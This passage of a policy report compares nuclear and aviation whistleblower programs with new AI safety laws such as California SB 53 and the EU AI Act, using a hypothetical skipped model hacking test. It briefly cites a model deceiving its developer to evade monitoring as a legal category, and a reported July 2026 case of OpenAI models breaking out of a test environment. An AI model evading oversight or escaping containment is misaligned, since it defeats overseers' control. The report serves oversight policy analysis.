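NRC employees can take complaints about the agency to its inspector general. In one case, someone alleged that a supervisor had suppressed violations that inspectors found at nuclear plants. The inspector general did not substantiate this, partly because the supervisor had sometimes changed position to agree with an inspector. In another case, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) partly substantiated a complaint that senior managers had not properly documented contacts with the nuclear industry about a type of electrical fire hazard. Those contacts influenced a regulatory decision that cost the NRC an additional $377,000 or so.

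Federal employees can also make disclosures to the Office of Special Counsel, which generally does not investigate them itself. If it finds a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing, it sends the disclosure to the head of the agency or department, who must investigate and report back. The whistleblower can comment on the report. The special counsel then judges whether the findings appear reasonable and sends them to the president and Congress. DOT employees who suffer retaliation can complain to the Office of Special Counsel or the inspector general's hotline.

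According to an undated AVweb article from Carolyn Lerner's time as special counsel in the 2010s, FAA employees had made 178 disclosures through this route since 2007, 89 of them about aviation safety. The Office of Special Counsel referred 44 of those to DOT, which substantiated all but five. That rate is far higher than for complaints in the FAA's or NRC's own programs, probably because the special counsel had already removed the weaker cases and FAA employees know the rules well.

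### Southwest Airlines

In the 2022 Southwest case, an FAA safety inspector and three other whistleblowers told the U.S. Office of Special Counsel that the FAA had been too lenient with the airline. The FAA investigated, and the office's *FAA Rushed Oversight of Accidents Caused by Pilot Error* summarizes what the agency confirmed.

Some of the allegations involved pilot error. In February 2019, a Southwest aircraft damaged both wings while trying to land at Bradley International Airport in Connecticut. A committee closed its report on the accident without further investigation, even though the National Transportation Safety Board was still investigating. The FAA found that Southwest and union officials had resisted its requests for more investigation and pushed for quick closures. The committee closed several reports this way despite evidence of "an intentional disregard for safety".

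The whistleblowers also alleged that FAA officials had wrongly let Southwest fly 49 aircraft it had bought abroad without verifying that they met FAA standards. By 2019, Southwest had thoroughly inspected 39 of the aircraft it had bought abroad and found undocumented, nonconforming or unverified repairs on 62% of those 39. FAA officials still declined to take immediate action on the rest and let the airline assess the risk itself.

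The FAA responded by training staff, planning regular audits of the incident program, improving how it manages the people who inspect imported aircraft, and replacing senior leaders in the office that oversaw Southwest. The special counsel judged its findings reasonable. So an agency can confirm serious charges against its own officials, at least when the president and Congress will see the result. But FAA officials had let the problems continue until four whistleblowers reported them to another agency.

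### Problems in more than one audit

Both agencies had trouble finding patterns in information they already held. The FAA's audit database recorded which manufacturing process an inspector had checked only if the inspector found a violation, so the FAA couldn't work out how often a process failed or which processes nobody had checked. A separate system tracked violations but could not flag repeats, so it would not have connected confirmed complaints about the same job in three different years. At the NRC, regional offices didn't talk to each other about the weld concerns. The NRC's allegation database listed reports of counterfeit parts under wrongdoing or falsification, which made them hard to count.

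The NRC later planned a category for counterfeit parts in that database, according to agency slides. Adding it would take little work and would let staff find related cases. The FAA's new systems will take longer, and inspectors may have to rely on spreadsheets and memory until they are ready.

Shallow investigation is harder to correct. At Peach Bottom, the NRC checked a company's answer with one phone call. The agency also reassured the Seabrook correspondent about a program that did not track counterfeit parts. NRC records do not always show clearly how thorough an inspection was. Inspectors must list the documents they "critically reviewed", but the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that nobody had clearly defined the phrase and that inspectors gave inconsistent amounts of detail. The NRC trained inspectors in all four regions in June 2025 and plans to add a definition.

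Agencies often respond to findings like these with training and new guidance. These work when staff do not know what to do, but are less effective when staff lack time or when a thorough investigation would embarrass their own office.

### What the audits cannot show

An audit that samples complaint files can't find complaints that were never recorded. Even a perfect random sample of the NRC's allegation database would have missed the Seabrook correspondent. The inspector general learned of the problem because people complained. Similarly, the 34 pressure allegations at Boeing were only those that Boeing had reported to the FAA, so they don't include employees who gave in to pressure and told nobody.

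Small samples also provide little evidence of how common a problem is. Checking one plant in each region was enough to show that counterfeit parts exist, but not to estimate how many of the country's reactors contain them.

Auditors can more easily check whether staff met a deadline or filled in a form than whether they reached the right conclusion. For example, the FAA could close every allegation of pressure on employees within 75 days by accepting whatever Boeing wrote. To find out how often the FAA gets these cases wrong, auditors would have to reinvestigate some of them and interview the employees involved.

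Audits are also slow and scarce. The Boeing audit took more than two years, and the door plug blew off about 18 months into it. The NRC's inspector general issued nine reports about the agency in the six months before October 2025 and two in the six months after. Those two were an audit of the NRC's finances and an annual list of management challenges. The office's active investigations rose from 27 to 45, and it cited constrained resources. It is now auditing how the NRC enforces violations that get a severity level, which include all willful ones at reactors. But it listed no audit of the allegation program as finished or in progress in either period, even though the NRC was about to split that program between two offices.

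## Whether an allegation program can work without binding safety rules

Nuclear plants and airlines need a license or certificate from the agency that investigates allegations about them. AI developers in the United States need no comparable approval, and lawmakers have written few technical rules for testing or protecting models. A regulator could still invite AI developers' employees to report safety problems, but it is less clear what it could do with the reports.

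In a hypothetical case, an AI developer promises in its safety framework to test how well each new model can break into computer networks before its staff start using the model. An engineer learns that the company skipped this test for one model and reports it to a government office.

### What an investigation needs from the law

The main argument for binding rules is that investigators need a requirement to compare an allegation with. This is why NRC staff draft a notice of violation early in a wrongdoing case. Investigators may close the case if the alleged conduct, even if true, would not violate any regulation. They must also seek the Commission's guidance before fully investigating a person's character or integrity in a matter unrelated to a violation. They would probably not pursue a report that a manager is reckless unless it pointed to a rule. In technical cases, too, the NRC can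 confirm an alleger's facts and still close the concern as unsubstantiated if it finds no inadequacy in the activities it regulates.

AIR21 has a similar limit. According to OSHA, it protects a mechanic who makes a report only if the mechanic reasonably believes that someone broke an aviation safety rule. An AI law copied from AIR21 would protect very few people until binding AI safety rules existed.

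Investigators also need records. NRC inspectors could compare the valve's October test record with the work orders because the plant must keep such records and show them to inspectors. The office that heard from the AI engineer might have only what the engineer gave it. Without subpoena power, it would have to send almost every allegation back to the company, which is the practice POGO objected to.

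The office would also need a penalty for false answers. Without one, the AI developer could reply that it had run the test, and the matter would probably end there.

### Hazards that comply with the rules

The opposing argument is that some dangers don't involve breaking a rule. A program limited to violations might reject concerns like Curtis Ewbank's about synthetic airspeed without considering whether they were right. This problem is probably worse in AI, where a new model may have abilities that nobody foresaw when writing the existing rules.

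The NRC accepts concerns that involve no rule violation, because its definition of an allegation covers inadequacies as well as violations. If investigators drop a case because no rule applies, it goes back to the technical staff, who can still inspect the plant, meet with its managers or ask for information in writing. The NRC could not cite the St. Lucie plant for an operations department where workers felt discouraged from raising safety concerns, but the plant still took corrective actions.

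However, St. Lucie's owner was obliged to cooperate. It holds an NRC license, has to admit inspectors, and faces penalties for lying to them. Those duties let the agency investigate a concern that no specific rule covers. An allegation program can therefore work without a rule for every hazard, but it is hard to see how it could work unless companies have a duty to produce records and answer truthfully.

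Binding rules also don't have to be detailed. FAA regulations make the pilot in command responsible for deciding whether an aircraft is in condition for safe flight. A pilot who refuses to take off with a strange fault can point to that regulation even if the FAA never anticipated the fault. Lawmakers who don't yet know which technical rules AI needs can still write general ones. They can require developers to follow their own safety frameworks, ban false statements about safety, and protect employees who report serious danger.

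### Making companies keep their own promises

California enacted the first US law of this kind, SB 53, in September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the unofficial copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The engineer's employer would break this law by skipping the test it had promised, even though California itself does not require anyone to test a model's hacking skills.

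The duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it handles risks from using its models internally. But the law does not set a level of danger at which a developer must stop, or a minimum strength for safeguards.

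Nuclear and aviation regulators already enforce some company documents in this way. The NRC cited TVA for breaking its own operating procedure at Watts Bar, and the FAA treats the manuals it has approved for an airline as standards. Unlike those manuals, a developer's framework doesn't need approval from California's government, so a developer whose framework promises little has few obligations under it.

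The penalty is also modest. Only California's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the duty covers. The NRC's maximum fine grows with each day of a violation and passes $1 million on the third day.

SB 53 does not give the state a right to inspect a developer or demand its test logs. The Attorney General would have to rely on the office's general powers or on what the company must hand over in a lawsuit. Illinois has gone further. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer will have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows the law and its own framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result.

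The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this independent verification a significant new requirement. The audit could well uncover the skipped test. But the company can redact the audit report before publishing it or giving it to the state, so officials might learn less than the auditor did.

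### Banning false statements about safety

SB 53 also prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The engineer's employer could therefore violate the law a second time by announcing that it had tested the new model as promised.

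The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a company that honestly but carelessly claimed to have run the test could still be liable. The standard is stricter than the FAA's rule on intentionally false maintenance records but more lenient than the NRC's accuracy rule, which even a reasonable mistake can violate. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the exemption among the changes that narrowed the original bill, along with a reduction in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

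Because of the exemption, it matters whether the engineer told anyone inside the company. Executives might reasonably have believed that the test took place if nobody had told them otherwise. It would be much harder for them to argue this if they had received the engineer's email a week before publishing their claim.

The ban has several gaps:

- It covers statements, and a false entry in an internal test log may not count as one, whereas the NRC's accuracy rule covers required records too.
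- SB 53 has no equivalent of the NRC's deliberate misconduct rule, so a manager who ordered a false log entry would not face a personal penalty under it.
- The ban applies to smaller developers of frontier models, but the section on penalties names only large ones.

### Protecting reports about danger

Like AIR21, SB 53 protects certain employees who report violations. It also protects them if they have reasonable cause to believe the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They do not have to identify a broken promise or false statement. A similar provision in aviation law might have suited Ewbank better than AIR21 did, because he could have argued that the MAX was dangerous without arguing that it was illegal.

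The threshold for danger is high. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also either help someone make a weapon, such as a biological one, or itself evade control or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. An employee who feared that a model would help a fraudster steal $10 million could not rely on this protection.

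Protecting a warning also doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. If the developer has kept its promises and told the truth, the Attorney General has no violation of SB 53 to sue over. The office may pass the employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. That could be the best use of a report about a danger that no rule covers yet, but only if someone who receives it has the power and the will to respond.

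### What binds AI developers in October 2026

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the Illinois law follow the same basic template as SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European Union has a broader law, the AI Act, and a voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with it. The White House accord is an agreement between President Trump and six companies.

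| | Main commitments | Who has to keep them | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; make no false statements about it | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework; file a disclosure statement | Same revenue threshold | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
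| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and an annual audit | Same revenue threshold | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027; framework and audits a year later |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks; give the European Commission information it requests | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025; fines a year later |
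| EU code of practice | Write and follow a safety and security framework | Developers that sign that part of the code | None of its own | Published July 2025 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | None | Signed September 29, 2026 |

If the engineer reported the skipped test today, only California of the three states could act. New York's penalties start in January 2027. The state originally allowed fines ten times as high but lowered them in an amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York will also prohibit large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026).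 This requirement resembles licensing, but a developer only has to file information and pay a share of the costs, and does not have to show that its model is safe. A developer that does not file, or does not correct false information, can owe $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

During 2027, Illinois could apparently penalize a developer for lying about its framework but not for ignoring it. The state's penalties take effect in January 2027, but its audits don't start until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI With New* (2026). The duty to have a framework also starts in 2028. The ban on false statements has no later start date of its own in the text the Senate passed, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments after that.

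The EU law comes closest to what the NRC has. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer that negligently or intentionally gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The code of practice is voluntary but has some legal weight, because a developer can sign it to help show that it complies with the law, and one that doesn't sign must show compliance another way.

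Trump called the White House accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court. On its own, it would give an investigator no power to question the engineer's employer. But if a developer covered by California's SB 53 falsely claimed to have the outside auditor it had promised under the accord, the state could argue that the developer had made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

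The state laws could also lose some of their force. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

### Vague promises and promises that change

A promise to run a test before staff use a model is easy to check, because the company either ran the test by then or didn't. Other commitments leave more room for judgment. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing a model with what it called High capability. If an engineer proved that a safeguard meant to meet that standard had failed in a tenth of its tests, the company could answer that the remaining risk was small enough, and an investigator would have to challenge its technical judgment.

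Vague wording can still be enforceable in a clear case. The NRC, for example, cited TVA for violating the general principles in its Watts Bar procedure. Similarly, a developer that applied no safeguards could hardly claim to have reduced the risk sufficiently.

New York may get more specific frameworks than California. A California framework describes how a developer "approaches" each subject, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. But a company could describe in detail how a committee chooses safeguards without committing to any particular ones. Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to make them vaguer, because a developer that promises to test every model takes on more legal risk than one that promises to consider testing.

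Some promises depend on what competitors do. In the same 2025 document, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). An investigator checking whether Anthropic should have paused might now have to assess its lead as well as its safeguards.

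SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made that change, and it allows developers to weaken their frameworks. A developer that makes a material change has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not define "material" or require the justification to be good. This flexibility helps when a developer learns that a test is useless or that a better one exists, but it also lets a developer drop a promise because keeping it has become burdensome.

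The 30-day period also creates a problem for investigators. If the engineer's employer skipped the hacking test on March 10, it could claim that managers had dropped the requirement on March 5, and it would have until April 4 to publish the change. Until then, the engineer would be comparing the company's conduct with a public promise that the company said no longer applied. Dated internal messages could show whether managers made the change on March 5 or invented it after the engineer complained.

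Nuclear plants have less freedom to change their commitments. Some needed the NRC's approval to test certain valves less often. Requiring approval for every change to an AI framework would be slow and might discourage developers from improving their tests. A simpler rule would be that a change takes effect only after the company publishes it, so everyone would know which promise applied on March 10.

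## How insider evidence could be used to check AI safety frameworks

By late 2026, employees of AI companies could report a broken safety promise through official channels. California's SB 53 protects reports to the state's Attorney General and to federal authorities, and the European Union runs an online inbox for anonymous reports. Lawmakers have written much more detailed rules about who may report than about what the recipient must do next.

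### Reporting in California

SB 53 gives its fullest protection to "covered employees", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most such incidents involve actual harm, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report.

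Contracts have been an obstacle to gathering insider evidence. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

Who counts as a covered employee under SB 53 is unclear. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis from January 2026, says the term could include everyone who works on information security or only part of a company's safety team. Employees who aren't covered are still protected if they tell a government agency that a large developer is ignoring its own framework, because ignoring it violates SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation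 of law to an agency. Employees need covered status mainly to report dangers that don't break any rule.

Excluding contractors leaves a bigger gap, because developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior. A contractor who works full time for one company might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but few people would want to rely on that when reporting a problem. Companies that evaluate models for a developer have no protection either. New York's general whistleblower law is broader, since it covers contractors and some dangers that don't involve breaking a rule. Once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, workers in New York will also be able to report a developer's failure to follow its framework as a violation of state law.

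The Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline and refers calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. SB 53 sets no deadline for this and does not require anyone to reply to the employee. It requires more of large developers, which must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors who are not accused in them.

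The quarterly reports also create useful evidence, because a director who has received one can hardly claim later not to have known what was in it. But the company may try to work out who wrote an anonymous report. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the company would probably succeed, especially if only a small group can use the channel.

California's Office of Emergency Services has a separate online portal where developers and the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. Someone who knows that a company skipped a promised test usually has no incident to report there, because the danger may never have caused harm. They could still report the broken promise to the office as a violation of law.

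If the company retaliates, the employee can sue, with the same burden of proof as in an AIR21 case. A judge can order relief while the case continues and has to consider whether the retaliation would scare coworkers out of reporting. The state can fine the company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue, so the main deterrent is the employee's lawsuit.

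### Reporting to the European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). They can attach documents and write in any official EU language.

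The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox through which the AI Office can ask whistleblowers questions without learning who they are. Being able to ask follow-up questions solves a problem with anonymous reports at the NRC, where a vague tip about the Quad Cities nuclear plant produced no result in 2024. The Commission also has a public complaints tool, but its users must identify themselves.

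The AI Office gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to Pingen. AIWI, a group that advises AI whistleblowers, says the office can assess a concern even if it turns out nobody broke the law. EU protection against retaliation began to apply to these reports in August 2026. An engineer in San Francisco could presumably use the reporting tool but should not count on EU law to protect their job.

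### The federal bill

The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. The main proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Grassley also tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before a new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

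The bill would protect people who report violations of federal AI law, a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, or security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. Federal employees have had similar protection for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required them to show that a catastrophe was coming. The defense-bill version would also protect contractors.

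The difference from SB 53 matters for cases like the July 2026 incident, when OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose an employee had warned the government beforehand that the test environment was weak. SB 53's protection for reporting dangers would have applied only if the employee had reasonable cause to fear harm above the law's catastrophe threshold. The federal bill would probably have been easier to rely on.

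California's law, though, better protects an employee who reports that a company has broken its own safety framework. Breaking the framework does not necessarily violate federal law, so the federal bill might protect the employee only if doing so also created a substantial and specific danger.

### How many people use these channels

Neither California nor the EU appears to have published figures on how much their whistleblower channels are used. California's Attorney General will begin releasing annual summaries of whistleblower reports in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Under the text in AGORA, these summaries will cover only reports that the Attorney General has reviewed and that came from covered employees, which would exclude a programmer outside the safety team. A low total could therefore mean that few people reported problems or that the state reviewed few of their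 reports.

### Comparison with the nuclear and aviation programs

| Feature | NRC | FAA | California | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open intake | Yes, from anyone and without proof | Hotline open to anyone; whistleblower office screens complaints | Hotline; protection depends on the person's job and the subject | People with a professional connection to the company |
| Deadline for triage | Review board within 30 days | None for screening; hotline investigations normally take up to 45 business days | None in SB 53 | Feedback within 3 months, exceptionally 6 |
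| Technical staff | Inspectors and engineers | Inspectors and engineers | State agencies still need to build expertise | Specialist AI office |
| Identity protection | Reasonable efforts; confidentiality agreements for some | Anonymous or confidential reports to the hotline | Exempt from public records requests, but no duty of confidentiality for the hotline | Anonymous inbox that allows replies |
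| Limits on referral to the company | Written conditions | Usually investigates first | None in SB 53 | Unclear |
| Power to obtain records | Inspections and subpoenas | Inspections | Attorney General's general powers or a lawsuit | Can demand documents and evaluate models |
| Written finding | On every concern | Report to hotline users who gave contact details | None required | Feedback, but its form is unclear |
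| Trend analysis | Yearly review by site | Yearly totals | Yearly summary from 2027 | None published |
| Outside audit | NRC's inspector general | Transportation Department's inspector general | None required by SB 53 | Unclear |

The EU channel is the closest to the older nuclear and aviation programs, mainly because reports go to an office that can investigate them itself. In California, the person who answers the hotline may have no connection to anyone who understands AI testing, so the state could receive a good report and not recognize it. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services get access to specialists and work closely together.

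California could add some of the missing features at little cost. It could set a 30-day deadline for deciding what to do with a report, or promise the employee a written answer, without hiring any AI experts. The NRC's yearly comparison of sites would be much harder to copy because it depends on having dozens of plants to compare.

### An invented allegation about an unfinished test

Suppose an AI developer promises in its framework to run a hacking test before it releases any new model. In the test, the model makes 500 attempts to break into simulated networks, ten on each of 50. On November 2, a manager stops the test after 200 attempts, on 20 networks, because the company has moved up the release date. The model has not broken into any of them. The company releases the model on November 9 and writes in its transparency report, which SB 53 requires, that it completed the test. The next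 day, an engineer from the testing team calls the Attorney General's hotline.

The missing 300 attempts could matter a great deal. If the model could break in once in every 100 attempts on average, it would have about a 13% chance of failing every time in a test of 200 attempts, but less than a 1% chance in a test of 500. This assumes that every network is equally hard. If the model were good at breaking into some of the 30 networks it never tried, even thousands more attempts on the first 20 could miss that ability.

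These records would settle most of the case:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The framework in force on November 9 | Whether the company had promised 500 attempts |
| The transparency report | What the company claimed to have done |
| Logs from the testing system | How many attempts ran, when they stopped, and which version of the model they used |
| Logs from other teams | Whether someone finished the test later |
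| Internal messages and the release approval | Who stopped the test, why, and who knew |

The framework and the transparency report are public, but the company holds everything else. The Attorney General would have to use the office's general powers or sue to get it, whereas the European Commission could demand it if the company offers the model in the EU. The independent auditors that Illinois will require could also ask for the logs, but not until 2028.

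Test logs might also be deleted before anyone asks for them. If a developer redacts a document it publishes under SB 53, it has to keep the unredacted information for five years, but the law has no similar requirement for test logs. A company that routinely deletes logs after three months could destroy the best evidence. Nuclear plants, by contrast, have to keep records of the tests the NRC requires.

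The engineer could help by giving the Attorney General copies of the logs. SB 53 protects the disclosure of information but doesn't mention copying files, so she might hesitate. A list of run numbers and dates would be nearly as useful, because an investigator could ask for those exact records and would notice if they were missing.

### Where the case would stall

The first delay is likely to be at the hotline. California law protects the engineer because she is an employee reporting a violation, but nobody has a deadline for deciding what to do about her report. The NRC's Allegation Review Board would have met by December 10.

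If the Attorney General's staff took up the case, their easiest next step would be to write to the company and ask what happened, which would be a request for information without the NRC's written safeguards. The company would then have time to prepare an explanation and, if six people worked on the test, a short list of suspects.

The company could not defend itself by saying that 200 attempts were enough, because it promised 500 in its framework. If it had promised only "thorough" testing, the Attorney General would need an expert to explain why 200 were too few.

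If the state gets the logs and they confirm the engineer's account, it would not have to prove that anyone meant to break the promise. The exemption for reasonable, good-faith statements might excuse the transparency report if its writers thought the test had finished, but it does not excuse the failure to follow the framework. The state could seek a fine, but SB 53 does not say the state can make the company finish the test or withdraw the model, so the public might remain exposed to the danger the test was meant to find.

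The European route seems better in principle, because the engineer could report anonymously and the AI Office could obtain the logs or test the model itself. But three months is a long time to wait when the model is already in use.

An earlier report would be more valuable, because a call from the state could change more before the release, but the engineer would have less legal protection. On November 3, the company could still have finished the test in time, so it had not yet broken its promise, and SB 53 protects reports that a developer "has violated" the law. She could argue that the unfinished test created a catastrophic risk, but that would protect her only if she were a covered employee and had reasonable cause to believe it. Lawmakers could fix this by also protecting reports that a company is about to break its framework.

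### Sending reports to auditors and embedded evaluators

An outside auditor could overcome several of these obstacles. Auditors already have a reason to ask for test logs, know how to read them, and can request logs for five models at once so the company cannot tell which model prompted the request. NRC inspectors similarly hide their interest in an allegation among routine checks.

Congress is considering wider use of outside reviewers. The FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in July 2026, would make developers of the most capable models plan for severe risks, report safety incidents to the government and let independent organizations check their work, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill in November to expand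 incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new ones.

The same legislation could also weaken insiders' current protections. The House package it came from would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models, and the override would have lasted three years. If Congress did that without requiring developers to follow their own plans, the engineer would no longer be reporting a violation, so she could lose her protection and the state could lose its case. Trahan's new version would override only less strict state laws.

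Connecting insiders to auditors would take further changes to the law. SB 53 lists the people to whom a covered employee can safely report, and outside auditors are not among them. If the engineer told an auditor about the unfinished test, the company could argue that she had leaked confidential information. A state could add auditors to the list, require them to make a finding on each report, and have them send serious cases to the Attorney General without naming the employee to the company.

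Auditors would need protection too, because the company pays them and may not rehire one who pursues insiders' complaints aggressively. Illinois will ban payment that depends on the audit's result, but a company could still switch to a more agreeable auditor. The company would have less influence if the state chose the auditor or had to approve a decision to replace one.

An evaluator who works inside the company would be more like the NRC's resident inspectors. They might notice that a test scheduled for two weeks had finished in one, and employees could mention a problem to them without looking up a hotline. But John Jasinski sent his letter about sleeping guards at Peach Bottom to the plant's resident inspectors, and the NRC still failed to find the guards sleeping. An embedded evaluator would need the authority to look at records and a duty to pass on what employees reported. A strict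 confidentiality agreement with the developer might prevent the evaluator from doing either.

### Objections

**Insiders' identities are easy to guess.** In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could name only two companies publicly known to have trained a model large enough for SB 53 to cover, OpenAI and xAI. Only OpenAI clearly met the revenue threshold for large developers. There are probably more now, but a yearly summary about a handful of companies will still be hard to anonymize. Within a company, only a few people may run a particular test. Their spouses often work in the same industry, and SB 53 does not protect family members from retaliation.

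This objection is strong against sending a company a letter about a specific complaint, but weaker against having a regulator or auditor collect test logs from every developer after every release. If the logs show that a test stopped early, nobody needs to mention the engineer, and the case no longer depends on whether people believe her.

**Investigations could expose trade secrets.** Test logs can reveal how a company builds and protects its models, and logs from a hacking test might contain working attacks. California exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests and requires officials to strongly consider trade secrets and security before they share a report with other parts of government. Auditors in Illinois may have to read sensitive material on the company's premises. These limits seem reasonable as long as the investigator can see the original records and the company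 can't decide which logs are relevant.

**Few people can judge whether a test was good enough.** Most of them work for AI developers or do business with them. A state would struggle to hire many of them, and anyone it did hire might have worked on the model under investigation. But many useful checks don't require that expertise. A competent investigator with access to the logs could count attempts, compare dates, and check whether the tested version was the one the company released. A small team could start with those checks and pay outside specialists to answer the harder questions.

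**Some people will report in bad faith.** An angry employee could exaggerate, and a competitor might pose as an insider. More often, people will probably be sincere but wrong. The engineer may not know that another team finished the remaining 300 attempts on November 6. An investigator should look for logs of those attempts before accusing the company.

California's SB 53 protects employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report, which should discourage invented claims. But covered employees need only good faith to use the company's internal channel. An employee with an honest but thinly supported suspicion could use that channel properly, lose their anonymity, and then have no claim under SB 53 if the company fired them. Protecting every good-faith internal report would bring in some weak complaints, but the company could check most of them against its own logs in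 an afternoon.
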